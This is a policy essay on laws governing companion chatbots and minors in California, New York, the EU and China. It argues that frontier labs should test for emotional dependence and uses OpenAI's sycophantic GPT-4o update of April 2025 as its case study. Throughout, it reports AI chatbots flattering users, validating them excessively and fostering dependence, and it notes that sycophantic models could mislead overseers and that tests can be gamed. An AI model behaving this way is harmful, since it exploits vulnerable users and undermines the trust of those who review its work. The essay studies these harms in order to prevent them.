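Operators must have a chatbot independently audited by 1 January 2029, or before they first offer it to the public if that is later, and every two years after that. They also need an audit before releasing a substantial modification if their own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. This rule gives operators a reason to conclude that the risk hasn't increased.

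The text contains two versions of the audit section, and a separate law on AI auditors determines which applies. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists that law as chaptered on 9 September 2026. California statutes normally take effect the following January, so the shorter version should apply. Both versions have the same deadlines and the same rules on who sees the results.

| Document | Who sees it |
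|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The operator and its auditor |
| Child safety policy | The public |
| Full audit report | The operator and its auditor, and the Attorney General if there is cause to ask for it |
| Summary of the audit | The Attorney General, within 30 business days |
| High-level summary of the audit | The public, within 90 days |

The auditor reports whether the operator has set up and followed policies that comply with the law, and describes any tests of its safeguards. The auditor doesn't have to run new tests on the chatbot. An operator could get a good report for carefully following a weak testing plan, though an auditor who read the plan might object to it.

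Parents will see only the safety policy and the high-level summary. The law doesn't require either to include test scores, so outsiders may learn more from OpenAI's current system cards than from the new documents. Confidentiality may make companies more candid with auditors and help prevent people from exploiting weaknesses, but outside researchers will find it hard to check whether the tests were any good.

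The biggest exemption is for operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which don't need an audit until 2032. The exemption would cover most dedicated companion apps, which did much worse than most general assistants in tests by Liao and colleagues.

### What happens to a company that doesn't comply

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a company carelessly skipped its assessment and a court counted 100,000 minors as affected, the maximum penalty would be:

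100,000 × $5,000 = $500 million

That would worry even a frontier lab. But the law doesn't define "affected", and a court might decide that a missing document affects only the children a proper assessment would have protected.

Families can also sue if a child suffers actual harm, but only over breaches of the rules for chatbots that minors can use, such as crisis protocols, default time limits and the 14 banned behaviours. For emotional harm, they must show serious emotional distress. The law doesn't let them sue a company for failing to assess its chatbot before release, but an untested chatbot could still lead to a lawsuit if it flattered or isolated a child, so companies have a financial reason to test for those behaviours.

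### Operators, developers and companies that ban minors

SB 1119 applies to operators, as SB 243 does, so a lab that only supplies the model for another company's app would probably have no duties under it.

If a small firm builds an app that plays a devoted boyfriend on a frontier lab's model and lets 16-year-olds use it, SB 1119 requires the firm to write the risk assessment. The firm is in some ways the right company to do this, because it wrote the persona and can test the finished product. But if it finds that the chatbot becomes possessive after a hundred messages, it can only change the chatbot's instructions, add a filter or switch to another model. The lab could retrain the model, but SB 1119 does not require it to do so or to share its own test results.

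If the firm earns less than $500 million a year, it doesn't need an audit until 2032 either. The lab's audit of its own chatbot wouldn't have to cover the app. A teenager could therefore spend years talking to a companion that runs on one of the world's most capable models without this law requiring an independent audit of the companion.

The law also leaves a gap for companies that don't allow minors. Once an operator has determined users' ages as the law requires, the assessment and audit duties apply only if it allows minors, so some companies will find it cheaper to ban teenagers than to test for their safety. An app for adults has to check ages and explain how it does so, but it doesn't have to assess how its chatbot treats a 15-year-old whom the check misses.

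### Why frontier AI laws don't fill the gap

Other laws apply directly to the companies that train the most capable models, but they concern different dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

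Emotional dependence doesn't seem to fit any of these. Even if a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides, they would have happened in separate conversations, perhaps years apart, and a court would be unlikely to call them one incident.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, seems to have the same limit. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) describes it as a law about cyberattacks and other destructive events that requires safety plans and reports of threatening incidents within 72 hours. These laws reinforce the focus of the labs' own safety frameworks, giving labs legal reasons to keep testing for cyberattacks but not to test for unhealthy attachment.

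### New York bans behaviours instead

New York has a separate law on chatbots and minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called it "the strongest kids’ AI safety bill in the country" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

The New York State Senate bill *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, and bans 12 "unsafe" features for minors. These include flattery, emotional appeals, personal opinions, unprompted questions about the user's feelings and any suggestion of a personal relationship. A company that doesn't check ages by an approved method has to remove all 12 features for everybody. The Attorney General can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

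The law requires no risk assessment, audit or test before release, but it could still lead to a great deal of testing because it applies if a banned output occurs "at any point" in an interaction. California, by contrast, requires reasonable measures, which allows for occasional mistakes. A popular chatbot sends so many messages that even a tiny failure rate would produce some banned flattery every day. A company can't estimate its legal risk without measuring that rate and knowing whether violations are counted per reply, per child or per feature.

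Some of the bans could stop a chatbot from helping. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has thought about hurting herself. If it asks on Tuesday how she is feeling, it uses personal information from an earlier session and asks an unprompted question about her emotions. Read literally, the law bans both. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum makes the more general criticism that the line between ordinary responsiveness and banned behaviour is unclear (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The Attorney General can write regulations, which might resolve some of this.

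New York came closer than California to covering developers. An earlier draft, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A*, listed a "chatbot developer" among the responsible parties, but the final version lists only operators and the individuals who control their compliance.

### Other states and Congress

Twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse, but exemptions may matter as much as the number of laws. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that all but one of a group of similar state bills exempted chatbots inside another service, which could spare Meta and Google. A law with this exemption would not protect a teenager who confides in Meta AI inside Instagram. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that tech companies are seeking exemptions for important products.

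Congress had not passed a comparable law by late October 2026. In June, the House voted 267 to 117 for a package on children's online safety without the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own, some covering chatbots, and that several senators called the House package "toothless".

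Two other federal bills address companionship more directly. A Republican and a Democratic senator introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June, partly in response to worries about children's emotional dependence on chatbots (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). A bill from July would require parental safeguards and ban romantic interactions with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)). A federal law could protect children in every state, but it could also override stricter state rules, and President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI.

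### Europe and China

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit a vulnerability such as their age, in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a companion that used guilt to keep a child from logging off, if the harm was serious enough. It doesn't specify how companies should test for this.

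The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering the developers that SB 1119 leaves out. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must assess "harmful manipulation" before releasing a model, whoever later builds an app on it. However, the code describes this risk in terms of large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A lab could reasonably take that to mean political persuasion rather than a chatbot that gradually isolates a lonely teenager. The code also gives public mental health as an example of a wider risk that developers might identify, which leaves more to their judgement.

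In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed the most specific rules for companion chatbots, in a draft on human-like AI services. Providers would have to warn users about dependence and could not design their services to replace human contact. They would also need a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors. The final rules may differ.

Under the draft, a provider would have to submit a safety assessment to the authorities when it launched such a service, and again when it reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. California requires a new assessment when the chatbot changes, but not when its audience grows. Growth matters because a harm too rare to show up in a trial can still affect many people in a large audience.

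## Should frontier labs have to test? The argument and the objections

From July 2027, California will make operators assess the chatbots they offer to minors, but a lab that only supplies the model for someone else's app can still ignore emotional dependence. The argument for requiring more of the labs runs roughly as follows:

1. Unhealthy attachment and related mental health harms are serious, and labs can foresee them when so many people, including minors, use their models.
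2. The way a lab trains its model contributes to these harms.
3. Tests can detect the relevant behaviour before release.
4. Corrections after release come too late for some users.
5. Labs are better placed than anyone else to run the tests.
6. The tests cost little compared with the harm they could prevent.

Therefore, labs should have to test for these harms before release, as they already test for biological and cyber risks.

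This conclusion is only about testing. It doesn't settle whether a bad score should stop a release or whether a good score makes a companion chatbot suitable for children, and supporters of testing disagree about both.

### Who wants tests

In a letter, 42 state attorneys general (2025) asked 13 AI companies to commit to 16 changes by 16 January 2026. The changes went well beyond safety testing. Companies would publish their test results before each rollout, let academics and civil society groups evaluate systems before release, recall a chatbot if they couldn't stop dangerous replies, and separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue. The attorneys general warned that companies without adequate safeguards may already be breaking state law.

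The Center for Humane Technology wants independent, public scores that let people compare companies. It hopes labs would compete on how well their models handle a crisis or encourage human contact, as they already do on coding.

Many clinicians want AI companions to be both tested and banned for minors. Psychiatric Times' *Protecting Children From Chatbot Companions* (2025) reproduces an open letter, with about 1,200 signatures, that calls for independent safety testing before launch and a ban on AI companions for under-18s. McLean, who co-wrote the letter, told an Oregon Senate committee in *Written Testimony* (2026) that testing isn't enough because the deeper problem is what happens when companions "work exactly as designed". Children learn to cope with relationships partly through small disappointments, such as a parent who misses a cue and then makes up for it, and a companion that is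 always attentive gives them no practice.

If McLean is right, a chatbot could pass every test of its replies and still be bad for a 14-year-old. But much of the research she relies on concerns young children and their caregivers, so applying it to teenagers and chatbots is reasonable but still a guess.

The trade associations that fought SB 1119 mostly objected to outside audits, detailed rules and legal liability, not to testing itself. OpenAI eventually supported the bill. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) treats that support as a change in how the company deals with state regulation.

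### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best test case for the argument is the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

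OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. For each one, it tested many small changes to the training process separately and then combined them. The April changes involved user feedback, memory and fresher data, and one rewarded the model for the kinds of replies that users gave a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

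Engineers made many candidate versions, picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tried these on a small share of users. The most successful was known internally as HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day.

| Check before release | Result for HH |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users | Among the best of the candidates |
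| Trial with a small share of users | Users liked it and returned more often |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | None |
| Emotional reliance test | None, though researchers at OpenAI were studying the subject |

The two accounts differ on what the experts noticed. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH prolonged conversations and validated users too much. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal review.

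What a testing rule would have to do depends on whether the team had identified the problem. If nobody had, OpenAI mainly needed a better test, but if the team had, OpenAI needed a rule that gave the team's warning some weight even when results with users were good.

OpenAI released HH because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and users immediately complained about the flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

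The version OpenAI went back to, called GG, was sycophantic too. Altman had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. A less validating default model came only with GPT-5 in August. The blatant failure therefore lasted about four days and a milder one more than three months longer. (Adam Raine died two weeks before the release of HH, so that version can't have contributed to his death.)

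Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. Its most important promise was to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence was imperfect and trials with users looked good.

OpenAI has only partly lived up to this. In May 2026 it released GPT-5.5 Instant despite a fall in the model's emotional reliance score, partly because a trial on live traffic looked fine. As with HH, good results from real users outweighed a warning. But the 2026 trial checked for undesirable replies rather than popularity, so OpenAI had a better reason to be reassured.

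### Is the evidence of harm strong enough?

Critics of a testing requirement can point out that nobody has shown how much harm chatbots cause. No trial has found that a few weeks of use damages the average adult's mental health, and there seem to be no comparable trials with minors. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition argued that "severe" psychological harm to a "reasonable child" is almost impossible to define because children differ so much in maturity and resilience. TechNet, another trade association, said SB 243 was too new to know whether it was working, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

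These are better arguments against a ban than against a test. A ban takes away something many people value, so it needs good evidence of harm. Testing produces some of the missing evidence, and users lose nothing unless the result is bad. Labs also began testing whether chatbots could help someone carry out a biological attack before any chatbot had done so.

The comparison with biological weapons has limits. A single attack could kill thousands of people, which justifies testing even if the chance of one is tiny. One teenager's dependence on a chatbot is a much smaller harm, but it is far more likely, and there are already plausible cases.

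The evidence that labs could foresee the harm is stronger than the evidence that their chatbots caused it. Gretchen Krueger, who was a policy researcher at OpenAI in 2020, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". That year, the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and some users became so dependent on their companions that they said they needed them to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Krueger tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found some of its replies disturbing. Some of her colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked.

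Four years later, outside testers of ChatGPT's new voice mode told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. That prompted OpenAI's first study of how the chatbot affects users emotionally, so the company had noticed possible attachment well before HH.

The Center for Humane Technology also points to social media, where it says strong evidence of harm came only after a generation had grown up with the platforms. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, so a sceptic could conclude instead that public alarm ran ahead of the evidence. Better measurement from the start would have helped in either case.

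### Model or product, lab or operator?

A lab could reply that harm comes from the personas, memory and notifications that the finished product adds to the model. Tests of companion apps support this. McLean cites a study that put 25 chatbots through simulated adolescent health crises. Companion chatbots responded appropriately about 22% of the time, compared with about 83% for general assistants. Scholars who advised the US Food and Drug Administration warn in a Stanford HAI comment (2025) that tests of the model sold to developers may be a poor guide to the chatbot people use.

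The HH episode shows that both the model and the product matter. ChatGPT's interface was essentially the same before and after the update, but its behaviour changed so much that users noticed at once, which is good evidence that training matters. Yet OpenAI reduced much of the damage on Sunday night by changing only the system prompt, a change an operator could also make.

If the product matters this much, perhaps the operator should do the testing. TechNet took roughly this view of the June draft of SB 1119, arguing that fixed time limits and notification rules would replace the operator's own risk assessment, which can fit each product.

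But only the lab can retrain a model it rents to other companies, and a problem in that model may affect hundreds of apps. Krueger's tests show that labs have long been able to check how a model might behave in another company's companion app.

It therefore makes sense for labs and app operators to divide the work. The lab would test the model with several demanding personas, such as a possessive boyfriend, and give operators the results. Each operator would then test the finished app. A lab that runs its own chatbot would have to do both.

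Labs may be best placed to run the tests, but that doesn't make them the best judges of the results. The Center for Humane Technology suspects that labs already track worrying conversations but have little incentive to share their findings. In April 2025, OpenAI had plenty of expertise but still released a GPT-4o update because users liked it.

### Can a required test stay honest?

The competition that the Center for Humane Technology hopes for would give labs more reason to train their models for the test, and a legal requirement would give them even more.

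Gaming a test is a smaller problem if the test is meant to catch accidents. OpenAI had no sycophancy test, so it didn't train HH to cheat on one, and even a fairly crude test would probably have detected the problem in a model that praised the idea of a soggy cereal café. Such a test was feasible, because Anthropic had developed one in 2022. For rankings and legal thresholds, where gaming is a serious concern, an outside body could keep the questions secret and change them regularly.

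It is harder to tell whether a good score means that people are safe. The scholars who advised the Food and Drug Administration worry, for example, that a simulated patient may reflect the quirks of the model playing it.

Some checks could make the scores more trustworthy. In *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*, the psychiatrist Frances (2026) interviews the software researcher Monperrus and the engineer Stenqvist, who want to sell such tests to AI companies. They would have their grader score conversations with known outcomes, such as documented cases of harm, compare its scores with clinicians' judgments, and write replies designed to fool it. These checks are sensible, but their test was still at an early stage, and Frances said it was far too early to know whether it was feasible.

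Other teams have since run many long simulated conversations, so feasibility is no longer much of an objection. It is still unclear how well the scores predict harm to real people, which is a good reason to be careful about giving any particular score legal force.

### Why not rely on monitoring?

OpenAI argues that its tests will sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use, especially on subtle matters such as tone. This is surely right. Simulations will miss some of what real use reveals, because no tester can anticipate every kind of person who will talk to a chatbot.

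But monitoring finds only the problems a company looks for. In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI noticed HH quickly because users posted ridiculous examples online. A teenager who feels understood by a flattering chatbot probably won't complain about it.

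Users' attachment to a model also makes its release harder to undo. Few users will mind if a lab fixes a security flaw, but many protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. The longer a lab waits to correct a model that encourages attachment, the more people the correction may hurt.

Business pressure also continues after launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Wanting more users doesn't prove that a company will accept more harm, but a lab will find it harder to choose a safer model over a popular one when it sees usage falling.

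Testing before release can catch a model that flatters almost everybody, but monitoring after release is better at finding the unusual user whom a flattering model has harmed.

### Cost, secrecy and lawsuits

Simulated conversations are cheap. Suppose that each one costs $1, including the grading, and that a lab runs 10,000 of them for each of five updates a year. Suppose also that it pays 50 clinicians $150 an hour for 40 hours each to write scenarios and check the grader:

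5 × 10,000 × $1 + 50 × 40 × $150 = $350,000 a year

The prices are guesses, but even ten times this amount would be minor for a company that trains frontier models. For a startup with ten employees, $350,000 could be several people's salaries. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, made a similar complaint about the annual risk assessments and audits in the June draft. The cost is a strong argument against giving every app the same duties as OpenAI, but not against a rule for frontier labs. Small firms would benefit if labs shared their results, because they could focus on testing what they had added.

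TechNet's objections to outside audits are more relevant to large labs. It said audits are expensive, expose sensitive technical information, and don't necessarily make products safer than good internal evaluation. The last point is plausible if auditors only check paperwork. It is less convincing if they run their own tests, since tests by outsiders have found weaknesses in most of the leading chatbots.

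The Chamber of Commerce's coalition also warned that making companies publish internal risk analyses could discourage candour and invite lawsuits. The warning has some merit. Adam Raine's parents cite OpenAI's published test scores in their lawsuit against the company, so honest testing can give a lab's opponents evidence that wouldn't exist if the lab hadn't tested.

Requiring every lab to test would reduce the advantage a lab gains by not testing. Labs might still choose easy tests to avoid embarrassing results, so someone outside the labs should specify at least some of the tests.

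### Would tests make models colder?

A lab could most easily pass a test for emotional dependence by making its chatbot stop sounding as if it cares. A distressed teenager might then get a list of phone numbers instead of a conversation. When OpenAI moved to GPT-5, some users found the new model colder, and by October Altman was promising that ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

Users' complaints that GPT-5 was cold are evidence that they lost something, but not that the new model was worse for them. It seems to have been more helpful than GPT-4o as well as safer. Nina Vasan, the psychiatrist who directs the Stanford lab that compared the two models, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. It also gave advice suited to a particular condition, whereas GPT-4o tended to offer a generic referral to a hotline.

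A good reply can be warm without agreeing with everything the user says. Monperrus and Stenqvist give the example of a user who feels that nobody cares. A therapist might say that this sounds overwhelming and ask what makes it feel that way. A sycophantic chatbot would agree that nobody understands the user and add that it is there for them. Both replies are kind, but only the therapist's gives the user a chance to think of a friend who does care.

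A lab is more likely to make its chatbot too cold if it is penalized for clingy replies but not for cold ones. Required tests should therefore also measure helpfulness, as OpenAI's MentalHealthBench does, and a lab shouldn't be able to improve its attachment score by making its chatbot much less helpful.

### Would they distract from catastrophic risks?

Labs have a limited number of safety staff, so work on risks to lonely teenagers takes time away from work on biological weapons. Someone who thinks AI could kill millions of people might reasonably want labs to concentrate on preventing that.

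The two kinds of testing mostly need different people, though. Psychologists and psychiatrists can write scenarios about attachment, and few of them would otherwise work on dangerous viruses. The tests also need little computing power. They compete mainly for the attention of the executives who decide on releases. If an unreliable test for emotional reliance kept delaying models that turned out to be harmless, executives might start to dismiss warnings in general, including those about weapons.

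A lab that learns to measure and reduce flattery makes some progress on both problems, because a model that tells users what they want to hear could also mislead the people who check its work. In 2021 a researcher warned of "sycophant models", which pursue human approval at the expense of everything else.

Labs should test for emotional harm at the same stage as they test for biological and cyber risk, and someone senior should be responsible for the results. The tests don't need the same thresholds, since lowering the thresholds for biological and cyber risk to include emotional dependence could make the labs' safety frameworks less useful for preventing catastrophes.

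### Four ways to require testing

A requirement to test could take several forms, and the HH update is a useful check on each of them.

| Option | Would it have stopped HH? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published results only | Only if it had required a sycophancy test and covered minor updates | A lab can publish a bad score and launch anyway |
| A score that blocks release | Probably, with a suitable test | Nobody knows where to set the limit |
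| Outside testing or audit | Possibly, if outsiders had tested HH before launch | Outsiders need access and time |
| Staged release with monitoring | No, because OpenAI did try HH on some users first | Some users meet the problem before the lab does |

Requiring labs to publish their test results is the least intrusive option, and it would help outsiders notice when a model gets worse. But in 2025, OpenAI publicly described its safety testing only for big launches, and it didn't announce HH in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. A publication rule would have to cover any update that changes how the default chatbot talks to people. Labs would also need to run some of the same tests, since parents can't compare scores from different tests.

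**A score that blocks release.** The nearest American precedent is AB 1064, the vetoed California bill that would have kept chatbots "foreseeably capable" of certain harms away from children. A numerical limit would be clearer, but it works only with a large enough test. Suppose that a lab may not release a model if more than 2% of its test conversations go wrong. One model has a true failure rate of 1% and another of 3%:

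| Independent test conversations | Chance of blocking the 1% model | Chance of releasing the 3% model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 3% |

If the lab tested only 100 conversations, the worse model would pass almost as often as it failed. With 1,000, the lab would seldom pass the worse model or fail the better one. But testing more conversations wouldn't show whether 2% is the right limit, because nobody knows how much real harm a given score predicts.

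A lab could instead compare each new model with earlier ones, preferably the best of them. The model it replaces may be a poor baseline. GG, for example, was already too sycophantic when HH replaced it.

A legal limit on flattery could also be challenged in court. The American Innovators Network argued that the draft's ban on excessive sycophancy was too vague, invited censorship and might violate the First Amendment. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the state could restrict what an AI produces on its own, but acknowledged that courts are only beginning to consider the question.

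**Outside testing.** The scholars who advised the Food and Drug Administration suggest copying the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency that measures the accuracy and bias of face recognition software submitted by companies. A similar body could run secret conversations on every major chatbot. It would need access to the version that people use, with its memory and personas. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, by four researchers who had studied the chat logs of 19 people harmed by chatbots, also calls for outside evaluators with access to the models.

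California has chosen audits, which Governor Newsom's office calls the country's first required independent child safety audits, according to TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026). An audit every two years would do little to catch a bad update, since OpenAI changed GPT-4o about every ten weeks. An automated outside test could probably keep up with updates that frequent.

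OpenAI's trial of HH failed because it measured whether people liked the model and came back, and a flattering model does well on both. A better trial would count replies that encourage dependence and look for signs of crisis. The release could be staged, starting with adults and including minors only once the results looked good.

Releasing a new model to a small share of ChatGPT's users first can reveal even fairly rare harms. One per cent of 500 million users is 5 million people. If 50 people in a group that size would normally show signs of a crisis in a given week, and 75 do with the new model, chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase. But the extra 25 people would already have been in crisis by then, so a staged release should follow the other tests rather than replace them.

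It also needs a safe version to return to. The attorneys general want companies to have proven recall procedures, and OpenAI's rollback was reasonably fast once it had decided to act, but GG, the model it went back to, was also sycophantic. Labs should keep an earlier model that has passed the tests, even if it is somewhat worse at maths.

A combination of these measures looks better than any one of them. A rule could require frontier labs to run a common set of tests on every significant update, publish the results with the number of conversations, and give an outside tester access before launch. If a model did clearly worse than the best earlier one, the lab would have to hold it back until it fixed the problem or a named executive publicly explained why the release was still justified. The attorneys general already want companies to name executives responsible for these harms. Under such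 a rule, OpenAI could still have released HH, but an executive would have had to sign a statement explaining why its popularity mattered more than the test results and the concerns of the company's own experts.
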